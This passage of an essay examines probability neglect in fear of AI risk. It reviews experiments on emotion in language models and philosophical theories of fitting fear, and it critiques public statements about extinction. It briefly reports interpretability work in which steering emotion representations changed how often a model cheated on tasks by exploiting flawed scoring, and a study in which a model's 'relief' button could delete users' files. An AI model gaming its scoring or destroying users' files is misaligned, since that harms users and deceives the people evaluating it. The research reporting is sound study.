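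The human pattern that the model was supposed to match is also in doubt. Tak and colleagues expected fear to reduce risk-taking, and the studies they cited include a 2022 meta-analysis. According to Lu and colleagues, that meta-analysis found no evidence that fear has this effect. A model that becomes extremely cautious may therefore be closer to the popular idea of fear than to how frightened people behave.

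### When reasoning helps

Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more rational. Raiyan found that telling models to think step by step made the identifiable victim effect almost three times as large. The instructions produced these average effects:

- No instruction to reason: d = 0.15
- Think step by step about the situation and the donation: d = 0.41
- Think about the victims' feelings and daily suffering: d = 0.28
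- Think about lives saved per dollar: d = −0.05

Both findings can be right because the tasks are different. A gamble comes with stated probabilities and prizes, so a model that writes out its reasoning can multiply them and compare the results. Raiyan's charity appeal allowed no such calculation, so a model reasoning about it had to work from what was in the prompt, and a child's story contains many reasons for sympathy. The effect disappeared once the instructions included a standard, lives saved per dollar.

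The fear prompts fit this explanation too. Qwen3-8B reasoned from the pretended fear to a cautious answer. Reasoning can correct an error when the task provides a way to correct it, but otherwise it may build on an emotional premise. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes another more likely, but has not yet checked this against the models' written reasoning.

The studies also used the word "reasoning" for different things. Tak and colleagues mostly compared models with their built-in reasoning switched on and off, while Raiyan told a mixed group of models to reason. DeepSeek R1, which its developers had trained to reason, gave more in response to statistics even without the instruction, and DeepSeek V3 gave more to the child. This hints that training a model to reason may have a different effect from telling it to, though the two models may differ in other ways.

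Calculation does not fully solve the problem. In Payne's stories, models that worked out the expected values were not clearly less affected by whether the story was about winning or losing. Bini and colleagues told models to act as rational investors who maximise expected utility. This modestly reduced their errors, but adding useful information to the instruction did not work. For someone who wants a sober assessment of a risk, it is probably better to ask a model for the probability, the size of the harm and the expected harm than to ask it to think carefully.

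### Advice to distressed users

Users tell chatbots about their own feelings, though most do not tell them to pretend to be afraid. In August 2026, Shin, Han and colleagues (*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*) tested whether a user's account of their feelings changes a model's advice about rash decisions. In one scenario, an office worker who has 500 online followers, earns about $75 a month from writing and has six months' savings wants to quit and write full time.

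The researchers held 324 conversations with six commercial models. Some users gave the facts without emotion over several messages. Others gave the same facts over the same number of messages but added that they were burnt out, lonely or desperate. Another model scored how strongly each reply encouraged the decision, from 0 to 100.

Distress raised the average score from 18.6 to 31.5, and paying for a company's best model did not reliably protect users from this effect. The score rose most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 25.0 to 47.6, while GPT-5.5's rose from 8.0 to 21.2. Claude Opus 4.8's score did not change significantly (10.1 to 6.9), but Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, became more encouraging.

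Two people scored a sample of the replies about 24 points higher than the model did, so the exact scores are uncertain. But they broadly agreed with the model about which replies were more encouraging, so the difference between calm and distressed users is more reliable than the exact scores.

The added emotion may have some bearing on the decision, although Shin and colleagues treat it as irrelevant. One distressed user said that writing was the only time they could breathe. A good adviser might take that as a reason to leave the job, even if becoming a full-time writer remained a bad plan. But the distress did not improve the user's savings or income, so it was no reason for a model to predict a better financial outcome.

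The users in this study wanted to take a risk, and their distress made most models more willing to encourage it. If a user were instead terrified of a rare side effect, a model might do the opposite and agree that the danger is serious. The study did not test this, but researchers could have calm and frightened users ask about the same one-in-a-million risk and check whether the model describes it differently.

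### Whether a model feels anything

None of these results requires a model to have feelings. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 showed several human errors, including availability and framing effects. It suggests that patterns in language alone might produce such errors, without the mental and emotional processes that psychologists use to explain them in people. Marks and Vollberg likewise say that their models' happiness ratings are not evidence that the models feel happy.

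Research on what happens inside models gives some reason to look beyond the text they produce. Raiyan cites work in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, identified a model's internal representations of emotions such as fear, distress and calm. Changing these representations changed what the model did, including how often it cheated on tasks by exploiting flaws in their scoring, so they do more than label emotional words. But a representation can have some of the effects of fear without the model feeling afraid, and the work did not test whether such representations cause the identifiable victim effect.

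*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), from November, compared what a model does with what it reports. Researchers pushed Qwen2.5-7B's internal numbers in a direction associated with pain, with a random push of the same size as a control. The model chose between a button that supposedly relieved its pain and one that did nothing. In some versions, the relief button also deleted all the user's files, or the user's poems and photographs of their children. The pain push affected the model's choices but did not make it more likely to report pain.

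The model's choices are not good evidence of pain either. In later versions of the work that introduced the buttons, models' choices did not depend on whether a button brought relief, and the November researchers kept the name "relief button" only because the task uses it. If a person pulled a hand from a hot stove and denied being hurt, we would doubt the denial because we know a good deal about how pain works in people. Nobody has comparable knowledge of language models, so neither a frightened answer nor a calm one settles whether a model feels anything.

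## Philosophical accounts of when fear fits a risk

The experiments suggest that fear often does not follow probability, but to call this a mistake, we need an account of what fear should follow. Most philosophers who discuss the question use a distinction that Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson drew in 2000 between whether an emotion fits its object and whether it is morally good to feel. In *The Good Fit*, Yao restates their warning against the "moralistic fallacy", which is to argue that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

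On their account, an emotion can fail to fit in kind, like fear of a harmless garden spider, or in size, like panic at a wasp. For Mason, whether an emotion is proportionate depends partly on how much it takes over a person's attention and how strongly it moves them to act. Mason leaves open whether the bodily feelings that make an emotion intense also matter. In one of Mason's examples, Tony's fear correctly presents something as mildly dangerous, but he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. His fear is too strong even though he has not misjudged the danger. A survey that asks only how afraid people feel would not measure these effects on attention and motivation.

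### Fear without danger

A fear can be reasonable even when there is nothing to be afraid of. A hotel guest woken at night by a faulty fire alarm has good reason to be frightened, although there is no fire. Philosophers call such a fear warranted but not fitting. A fear can also be fitting but unwarranted, as when a horoscope makes someone afraid to take a lift whose cable happens to be about to snap.

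Blatter shows that this distinction faces a problem if danger is a probability of harm. Suppose your broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, and your phone dies before you can ask about your own shares. You are afraid that you have lost everything, and the fear seems justified. But you know that your money is already either gone or safe, so there is no longer any real chance of losing it in the crash. If a warranted fear is one that you have good reason to think fitting, yours is not warranted.

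The way out depends on which kind of probability makes something dangerous, and each candidate has a cost.

| Kind of probability | Cost |
|---|---|
| The real chance, fixed by the state of the world | The investor's fear cannot fit, and the investor can know that |
| How likely the frightened person believes the harm to be | Almost any fear fits, because frightened people usually believe that harm is likely |
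| How likely the person's evidence makes the harm | Fit and warrant become the same thing |

Blatter's solution is to treat warrant as the more basic standard. A fear is warranted when someone's evidence justifies more than trivial confidence that harm will happen or already has.

Judging fear by the evidence suits disputed technologies. How a particular AI system works may already determine whether it would escape human control, even if nobody can tell. While that fact is unknown, people's fear of the system can be checked only against the evidence. By this standard, if a technology turned out to be safe, that would not prove that the people who feared it were foolish.

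### Likely harms and easy ones

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks probability is the wrong measure of risk. On his modal account, a risk is high when little about the world would have to change for the harm to happen. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, similarly argues that safety depends on what could easily happen, not on probability. The two measures usually agree. A worn-out car, an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, is always on the brink of breaking down and is also likely to break down.

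Pritchard separates them with two imaginary bombs, which *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) examines in detail. Each is hidden in a populated area and has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding. The first explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence of Polish in her next speech. Expected harm is the same for both, but Pritchard considers the lottery bomb far riskier, because a few balls falling in a certain way would be enough to set it off.

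Ebert and colleagues asked 105 people in Britain which of the two bombs they would rather live near. The second bomb was chosen by 55 people and the lottery bomb by 17, while 33 had no preference. However, most people judged the two equally risky, and only about a third thought the lottery bomb riskier. Some may not have believed the odds for the second bomb. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 for a similar ten-goal win. If all three events were that unlikely and independent, the chance of an explosion would be about 1 in 125 billion.

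A third bomb is a harder case for Pritchard's modal account. It also depends on six lottery numbers, but they are drawn from 99 instead of 49, so the chance of an explosion is about one in a billion. The balls still only have to fall in a certain way, so the account seems to rate this bomb as just as risky as the first, although it is about 70 times less likely to explode.

The account is also hard to use. Nothing is closer to the actual world than the actual world, so if a wall contains asbestos, the modal risk that it does is as high as it can be. Someone wondering whether to drill into the wall cannot call the risk low without already assuming that there is no asbestos.

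Ebert and colleagues prefer another alternative to probability, measuring risk by how little explanation a harm would need if it happened. A lottery result needs no explanation, but the Queen suddenly speaking Polish would. They suggest that ordinary talk of risk mixes this idea with probability, and that feelings may track the need for explanation while calculation tracks the odds. If so, vivid harms frighten people partly because people can easily see how they could happen, and some apparent probability neglect is a correct response to another kind of risk.

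This suggestion cannot excuse much probability neglect. A 1% chance and a 99% chance of the same electric shock might need equally little explanation, yet nobody would be indifferent between them. Ebert and colleagues accept that their measure cannot meet every need people have for a concept of risk, because it also rates the two lottery bombs as equal. How easily a harm could happen may be a good reason to look into it, but how much fear is fitting must also depend on the harm's probability.

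### Four rules for the size of a fear

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people.

- At a 0.1% chance: 0.001 × 100 million = 100,000 expected deaths
- At a 10% chance: 0.1 × 100 million = 10 million expected deaths

The expected harm differs a hundredfold. Four rules give different answers about how much the fear should differ.

| Rule | What it asks of someone facing 10% instead of 0.1% |
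|---|---|
| Proportion: fear matches expected harm | A hundred times as much fear |
| Threshold: fear fits once a danger passes some line | Some fear in both cases, if both pass the line |
| Ranking: greater dangers cause greater fear | More fear, by any amount |
| Responsiveness: fear changes when the evidence on probability changes | More fear on learning that the chance is 10% and not 0.1% |

Nobody could keep their fear in proportion to expected harm, though this rule sounds the most exact. If the 10% catastrophe deserves a fear of 10 out of 10, the 0.1% catastrophe deserves 0.1. Every other danger has to fit on the same scale. A roofing job with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one worker has an expected harm of 0.001 deaths, so it would deserve a billionth of a point. A roofer would not notice a fear that small, and might not wear a harness.

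A defender could reply that a fear may be fitting even if nobody can feel it, just as a sum may have a right answer that nobody can work out in their head. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nearly every fear anyone has felt was mistaken. The rule works better for how strongly a fear moves people to act, which Mason counts as part of the fear's strength. People can spend a hundred times as much money on one danger as on another, and governments do. But attention is more limited, since someone who thinks about one risk for ten minutes a day would have to think about a risk a hundred times larger for nearly 17 hours a day.

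D'Arms and Jacobson's own definition of danger works like a threshold. In their book *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023), as Mason quotes it, the dangerous is whatever is "sufficiently likely and sufficiently bad" to merit a person's full and immediate attention. Human fear can meet this standard because it only has to arise once a risk passes the threshold. But both catastrophes presumably pass it, and if fitting fear requires nothing more, someone who fears them equally has made no mistake. The threshold can therefore be used to judge whether fear is fitting, but not to fault probability neglect among the dangers above it.

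Ranking fears by probability rules out fearing the 0.1% catastrophe and the 10% one equally. It allows ratings of 4 and 7, but also 9.8 and 9.9, because both pairs are in the right order. People can follow the rule because it requires only that order, but for the same reason it doesn't distinguish someone whose fear is proportionate from someone who is terrified of everything.

The responsiveness rule compares a person's fear before and after they get news about a danger. It can be applied to one person and one danger, and it doesn't require agreement on how strong the fear ought to be. Two people may feel the same dread today, but only one of them might be calmer tomorrow if the estimated probability fell from 10% to 0.1%. The rule is lenient, since a chronic worrier whose fear fell only from 10 to 8 would pass. It also tests warrant more than fit, because a fear that follows misleading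 evidence can end up far from the real danger. Still, it identifies probability neglect more directly than the other rules do.

### One chance in a trillion

Very small chances of enormous harms raise a different problem for the rules. A one in a trillion chance that all 8 billion people will die amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, so by the rule of proportion it merits eight times as much fear as the roofing job. If extinction would also prevent 10 million billion future lives, and each counts as a death, the expected loss rises to about 10,000 deaths, or 10 million times that of the roofing job. Nearly all of the fear merited under the rule would then depend on a guess about how many people might one day live.

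In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call theories that endorse this kind of reasoning reckless. Under a reckless theory of the value of life, someone should give up a certain 100 more years for a gamble that offers a one in a trillion chance of a vastly longer life and immediate death otherwise. The alternative is a timid theory, under which there is some point where it is wrong to accept even a slightly smaller probability of saving lives, however many more lives might be saved. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a theory can avoid being either reckless or timid only by rejecting the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

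Ranking by expected harm is reckless too, although it disturbs a person's peace of mind less. Someone who followed it would have to fear the trillion-to-one chance of extinction more than the roof, but only slightly.

A minimum probability below which fear is never fitting would rule out fear in such cases. Martin Smith points out that people ignore small risks all the time in daily life, although expected utility theory, the best-known formal theory of decisions, doesn't allow for this. Some regulators also disregard risks below a set level. But small risks add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discarding very small probabilities, puts the chance of dying on a bicycle at about one in a million for every 35 miles. A cyclist could reasonably ignore that risk on any one 35-mile ride, but over 1,000 such rides the total is about 1 in 1,000, the same as the roofer's. The minimum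 would have to apply to the whole habit and not to each ride, and it is not always obvious which risks to group together.

These puzzles give no reason to dismiss the 0.1% catastrophe. Its probability is a billion times greater than one in a trillion, and people wear seat belts against much smaller risks. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, notes that an unlikely disaster can be the most important consideration in a decision. Its importance depends on a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

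### When nobody knows the odds

An expert's very small estimate can also be less reassuring than it looks. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, 2010) points out that such an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious error, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance of disaster is then about 1 in 10 million, roughly 100 times their estimate.

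- If the argument is sound: 0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in a billion
- If it is flawed: 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the official figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. So a layperson who still feels a little uneasy after hearing "one in a billion" is not necessarily neglecting probability.

Sunstein, otherwise a critic of public fear, has proposed a precautionary principle for potential catastrophes to which regulators cannot assign probabilities. He thinks it can make sense to take special measures against the worst outcome in these cases, but says regulators must consider what the measures cost and whether they create dangers of their own. He rejects stronger versions of the principle because both action and inaction usually carry risks. Halting a technology, for example, might prevent one disaster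 but also prevent the discovery that would have stopped another.

This is a principle for action, and a government can follow it without anyone feeling afraid. If people applied it to their feelings, it would come close to making probability neglect fitting, since it tells them to concentrate on the worst case. That might be defensible when there is no evidence about probability, but the odds of an AI catastrophe are disputed rather than wholly unknown. The sceptical forecasters who put the chance at 0.12% and the concerned ones who put it at 20% all gave reasons, and someone who looked only at the worst case would ignore them.

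### Fear for oneself and for everyone

A 0.1% chance of human extinction gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it, the same as the roofer's risk. Someone who thinks only of their own death should therefore be about as frightened as the roofer. Counting everyone's deaths raises the expected number from 0.001 to 8 million.

Both can be fitting on Blatter's account, because he defines danger as a probability of harm to something valued, which need not be oneself. One of his cases is the fear that your mother was on a plane that has crashed. He considers it rather self-centred to insist that you really fear your own life without her. What a person has reason to fear therefore depends partly on what they care about. Respondents to the German survey of 71 possible futures rated how risky each one was for them personally, so a moderate score for the destruction of humanity is weak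 evidence of how much they feared for anyone else.

Looking only at each person's own risk can also give odd results when people choose whom to protect. Suppose they can prevent either a 1% chance that a million people will go blind or the certainty that five people will. Each person in the larger group faces only a 1% risk, but the expected number of people who go blind in that group is 10,000. Francis (2024) argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of the same harm to a few who are certain to suffer it.

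Hans Jonas went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, by claiming that people ought to fear. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* defends such claims if they mean that people should deliberately try to imagine what is at stake. It also observes that such claims put pressure on others to share a group's feelings. Trying to imagine the stakes could correct people's numbness to very large death tolls. But an argument that people should be afraid because fear would make them act responsibly shows only that the fear would be useful. The fear is fitting only if there is a danger, or at least evidence of one.

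### Whether emotions reveal what the figures omit

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher of technology and emotion, thinks the usual contrast between emotion and reason is mistaken. In *Emotions in the Evaluation of Legal Risk*, Ware describes Roeser's view that emotions help people judge the ethical side of a technological risk, and that sympathy, empathy and imagination contribute to moral understanding. For example, someone who pictures the families living beside a chemical plant may notice an injustice that a calculation of expected harm leaves out.

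The obvious objection is that this would justify any fear. Anyone frightened of vaccines or phone masts could claim to have perceived something missing from the statistics, and no figure could prove them wrong. Letting danger depend on what the frightened person believes creates a similar problem.

Evidence from mock trials gives the objection some support. Ware describes a study by Bright and Goodman-Delahunty in which some mock jurors saw gruesome photographs of a murder victim's wounds. They convicted more often than jurors who saw no photographs, and they rated the prosecution's evidence as stronger. Anger at the defendant partly explained the difference. Their anger may have reflected how terrible the crime was, but that had little bearing on whether the defendant had committed it. Fear can similarly mislead people if the horror of an outcome makes it seem likely.

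Roeser's view does not have to go that far. Ware accepts that emotions do not guarantee moral insight and says people should examine them critically. If a fear is supposed to reveal that a risk is unfair, others can check who bears the risk, who profits from it and who agreed to it. Unfairness can make the risk morally worse and justify indignation at the company, but it is not evidence that the plant is likely to explode.

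Ware also takes up a question that Roeser and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist suggested for public consultations on nuclear power: "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" The answer can distinguish worry about probability, which a safer reactor would ease, from worry about consent, which a vote would ease. If no change would reduce the fear, it is hard to see what anyone could learn from it about the reactor.

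## A standard of fitting fear for AI risk communicators

People who write warnings can also ask what would make their readers less worried. If a leaflet about AI would be just as frightening with a far lower probability of harm, the fear it causes has little to do with how likely the harm is. The five rules below build on this idea and draw on research into probability neglect, though nobody has tested them as a set.

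- State a probability or a range, and say whose it is.
- Compare it with something the audience can feel.
- Use vivid detail only alongside the likelihood.
- Ask whether the message would frighten people as much if the probability were a hundred times lower.
- Ask whether a reassuring message would calm people as much if the probability were a hundred times higher.

### Reasons for the rules

A reader who isn't given a probability has to guess one, often from how horrible the harm sounds. A number alone is not much better, because the reader also needs to know which outcome it refers to and over what period. The *List of p(doom) values* from the campaign group PauseAI collects well-known people's estimates of the probability that AI will lead to disaster. It warns that these estimates refer to different outcomes and often leave out the period.

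Communicators who give a number should also say whose estimate it is. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10% to 20%, but also called such estimates a "wild guess". Readers should trust "Hinton guesses 10% to 20%" less than "research puts the risk at 10% to 20%", although the figures are the same.

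*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) reports that many communicators avoid admitting uncertainty because they fear how their audience will react. That fear may be misplaced, since the Communication Initiative summarises research in which people trusted balanced, open messages at least as much as persuasive ones. *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023) lists five rules from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies risk communication, including disclosing uncertainties and stating how good the evidence is. The centre's first rule, to inform and not persuade, is stricter than anything proposed here. A campaigner who wants a treaty on AI cannot follow it, but she can still try to make the fear she arouses fit the risk.

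Risk communicators use comparisons because small probabilities mean little to most people. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, suggest that this is one reason the amounts people say they would pay for safety vary too little with the size of the risk. But a comparison can also evoke feelings that don't come from the risk being described. PauseAI's list places ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette among the experts' estimates. Readers can easily picture the gun, but few will calculate that the chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%, if the player spins a six-chamber cylinder before each pull.

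Coin tosses are duller, but they hide differences. The concerned forecasters' 20% chance of an existential catastrophe is a little lower than the chance of two heads in a row (25%), and the sceptics' 0.12% is close to the chance of ten in a row (0.1%). Ten heads sounds only about five times as hard as two, which badly understates the gap between the forecasters. A box of 1,000 envelopes shows the gap more clearly, without a frightening image. The concerned group thinks about 200 of the envelopes contain the catastrophe, and the sceptics think about one does. Format trials have given mixed results for comparisons, so communicators should test the envelopes on readers before using them.

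The mathematician Timothy Gowers combines vivid detail with likelihood in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. The grandson makes the harm vivid, and the same sentence gives the probability and the period. The question would be much easier to answer if the probability were 0.3%. The 30% is not his own estimate, as he says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

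In the probability-swap test, the writer copies the message, divides the probability in the copy by 100, changes whatever the new figure makes false, and compares the two versions. A message with no probability in it fails because the two versions are identical. The sceptical and concerned forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of roughly 100, so a message that fails would suit either group equally well. The test applies the responsiveness rule, not the rule of proportion, so it doesn't require the second version to convey a hundredth of the fear.

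A post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, does well by this standard in principle. In the post, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Hubinger writes that AI could kill all humans and adds, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The post would be much less alarming if the figure were 0.1%, at least to a reader who takes in the number.

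Many readers may not, so the swap also needs to be tested on real people. Researchers would show each copy to a different group, then measure how afraid readers are and how likely they now think the outcome is. Two more groups would each see only one of the two numbers, in a plain sentence. If those two groups are equally afraid, the fault lies at least partly in how people respond to probability, and the writer is less to blame.

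### Three messages about extinction

In May 2023, Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many other experts signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement includes no probability, so it fails the swap test.

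The failure matters less for what the signatories wanted governments to do. A 0.12% chance of losing 8 billion people is 9.6 million expected deaths, and a government could reasonably make that a priority. But the statement doesn't help readers decide how frightened to be. The comparison is also unclear, since AI could resemble nuclear war in importance, severity or likelihood. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the one people had signed. One journalist covered the statement in an article titled *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023).

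DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which explains that the statement was kept short because people find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and a short statement might open up discussion. Leaving out a number also made it easier for people with very different estimates to sign.

In the second message, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." At first sight this seems to pass the swap test, because "If anyone builds it, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies" is plainly less frightening.

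But the passage covers only how likely people are to die if somebody builds the AI. Their overall risk also depends on how likely somebody is to build it. Suppose, for illustration, that building it would be fatal 95% of the time.

- If there is a 50% chance that someone builds it this century: 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5%
- If there is a 0.5% chance: 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.475%

The danger is a hundred times smaller in the second case, but the same passage could describe both. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time forecasting how quickly such systems may appear. They write that people can still prevent superintelligence, which implies that the deaths are not certain, but a reader cannot get a figure from that.

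Their confidence is a separate matter. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* defends the book on the ground that its thesis is about what would happen, not about whether readers should be more than 90% sure of it. People do normally talk this way, and an engineer can say that a bridge will collapse without adding a percentage. Still, readers of a flat prediction can't tell whether its authors are 70% or 99% sure, and the sentence about hyperbole makes 99% seem more likely. In *Book Review*, a sympathetic reader amends the title to "everyone (probably) dies". Adding "probably" helps, although it could mean anything from 55% to 95%.

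An example of reassurance comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, reports his answer to predictions of an AI catastrophe by 2030: "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." In form, this follows the rule on probabilities better than the other two messages do, because it has a number and a time period, and it is clear whose estimate it is.

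The swap test can't be applied to Huang's answer until he gives a small positive figure, because a hundred times 0% is still 0%. In the shock experiments, the step between possible and impossible was the one that changed people's fear, so "0%" may calm an anxious viewer in a way that "0.01%" would not. Huang may be nearly right, since the expert panel's median estimate for even a lesser catastrophe by 2030 was at most 1%. But a viewer could think his answer applies to AI in general, when it covers only the next few years. Hubinger's estimate runs to the middle of the 2030s, so the two men disagree less than they seem to.

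Huang suspects that people who stir up fear have ulterior motives. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that the AI industry runs on, so viewers might suspect his motives too, though neither side's motives are evidence about the probability of catastrophe. He also accepted that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, which a clip of the "0%" remark would leave out.

Other reassurers give no figure. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. Readers can examine this reason, but they cannot tell from it whether Franzen puts the risk at 5% or one in a billion. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's lack of concern, which a person could feel about a risk of almost any size.

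### Rewriting the 2023 statement

A version of the one-sentence statement that follows the rules might read:

> AI could one day kill everyone, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Suppose the world has to open one of 1,000 envelopes by 2100. In one project, a group who doubted the danger thought that about one envelope held an existential catastrophe caused by AI, such as human extinction, while a group who feared it thought that about 200 did. We who sign this have different estimates, but we agree that even one such envelope is enough to make this risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

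Dividing both figures by 100 leaves about one envelope in 100,000 for the doubters and two in 1,000 for the others. The message becomes noticeably calmer, as it should, and some people who would have signed the first version might reasonably refuse the second.

The new version leaves out expected deaths on purpose. Gowers points out that cutting the risk by 0.1%, or one envelope, would save over eight million lives on average. The figure is useful for setting budgets, but many readers would picture eight million people dying, when the possibilities are that everyone dies or nobody does.

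The rewritten version has drawbacks. It is about four times as long as the original, and newspapers might print only the first six words. It would also lose any signatory who thinks the risk is 10% but wouldn't make a 0.1% risk a global priority.

### Too little fear or too much

Soares thinks people who worry about AI mostly understate the danger. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. They went no further than saying, for example, that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that this could start in as little as three years.

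Soares also blames timidity for the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He asks why supporters who believed that everyone might die were asking for paperwork. A friend who helped draft the bill thought instead that it had been slightly too controversial, and Soares admits that the episode fits both views. His better evidence is the praise his book received before publication, which was strong from five of about seven national security professionals. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom he approached declined to comment, and friendly early readers don't represent the public. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked ordinary Americans, messages about extinction came last.

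Psychic numbing gives his side a stronger argument. If people feel barely more about a million deaths than about a thousand, a picture of one child may bring them closer to the fear that billions of deaths would merit. Some people also avoid the subject. Gowers put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because he worried it would force him to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. A vivid message might lead someone like him to face the subject, or give him another reason to avoid it.

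Vivid detail can help fear match the size of a harm, but it contains no information about how likely the harm is. The standard therefore allows any amount of accurate vivid detail as long as the likelihood appears next to it. Advocates may find that stating the likelihood weakens the effect, as statistics weakened the effect of personal stories in two experiments on giving. If numbers did the same to fear, a message could follow every rule and still leave people less afraid than the danger merits. The first remedy to try would be a better comparison.

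Other critics think there is already too much fear. Franzen cites a September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The poll can't show that the public's fear is too strong, although the figure looks high beside the expert panel's median of 2% to 10% for a catastrophe by 2100. "Threaten" is much weaker than "kill", "eventually" has no end date, and a think tank has accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

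Huang told an interviewer that predictions of doom are "hurtful" and could lead young people to avoid college for fear that AI will eliminate their job prospects. This conflates doom with job loss, and the two dangers need separate probabilities. Marcus argues instead that a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer, with investors adding billions each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise sees the warnings as advertising. Marcus does not estimate how much investors would have spent without the warnings, and they had plenty of other reasons to spend.

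Even if the critics are right about the harm, the fear could still fit, because a danger is no smaller when talking about it raises a company's value. The standard only rules out fear that doesn't fit, and someone might still have good reasons to keep quiet about a danger that people would be right to fear. Communicators who do speak can also tell people what to do, although this is easier for hepatitis than for superintelligence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages generally worked, and worked better with information on how to respond.

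### When nobody agrees on the number

Huang also complained that a 10% estimate is "not grounded on science", and Hinton partly concedes the point by calling his estimate a "wild guess". If there is no sound estimate, the standard may not constrain communicators, because they could pick whatever number would justify the fear they already wanted to cause.

One reply is to ask communicators for conditional honesty. They should arouse the fear that would fit if their own estimate of the risk were right, and they should state that estimate, defend it and admit that others disagree. By this standard, Hubinger, who puts the risk at over 10%, may sound alarmed. Someone who privately puts it at 0.1% should not sound as alarmed as he does, and someone who privately puts it at 10% should not issue reassuring press releases.

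This rule forbids some behaviour even though nobody knows the true probability. Marcus reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, they are breaking the rule by sounding too calm in public. Journalists could look for breaches by comparing what a company's leaders tell investors, regulators and the public about the same risk over the same period.

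Conditional honesty doesn't help with someone who is sincere and wrong. A person who has convinced himself that the risk is 90% can state the figure, defend it at length and terrify an audience without breaking any rule. If the evidence supports only 1%, his audience's fear would be far too strong. Requiring him to defend the figure helps a little, because others can challenge his reasons, but the sceptical and concerned forecasters both gave reasons and their estimates stayed far apart.

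It also doesn't tell listeners whom to believe. Someone who hears Hubinger and Huang on the same evening may hear two honest people and still not know how afraid to be. Hearing mainly one side may make this worse. Kestin and Soares found that people at the Harvard event whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence in them (a correlation of 0.29), although experts disagreed as much after the talk as before it.

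### Chatbots

A chatbot that explains AI risk should follow the same rules, with some changes. It has no obvious basis for an estimate of its own. Language models tend to give similar figures, but they learned from much the same writing, so their agreement should not count as many separate opinions. A chatbot should therefore attribute each figure to the people who gave it, state the outcome and period it covers, and include both high and low estimates. If a user insists on the chatbot's own estimate, the chatbot should label it as a model's output and explain its basis. It can be gentler with frightened users, but it should give them the same figures as calm users, because a user's feelings don't change the risk.

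Auditors could check this with the probability swap. They would give the chatbot a short briefing on a danger and ask it to explain the danger to the public. The briefing would put the probability at 0.2% in half of the conversations and 20% in the rest. In half of the conversations at each probability, the user would write as someone badly frightened. Other people would then read the explanations and rate their own fear from 0 to 10. The ratings below are made up.

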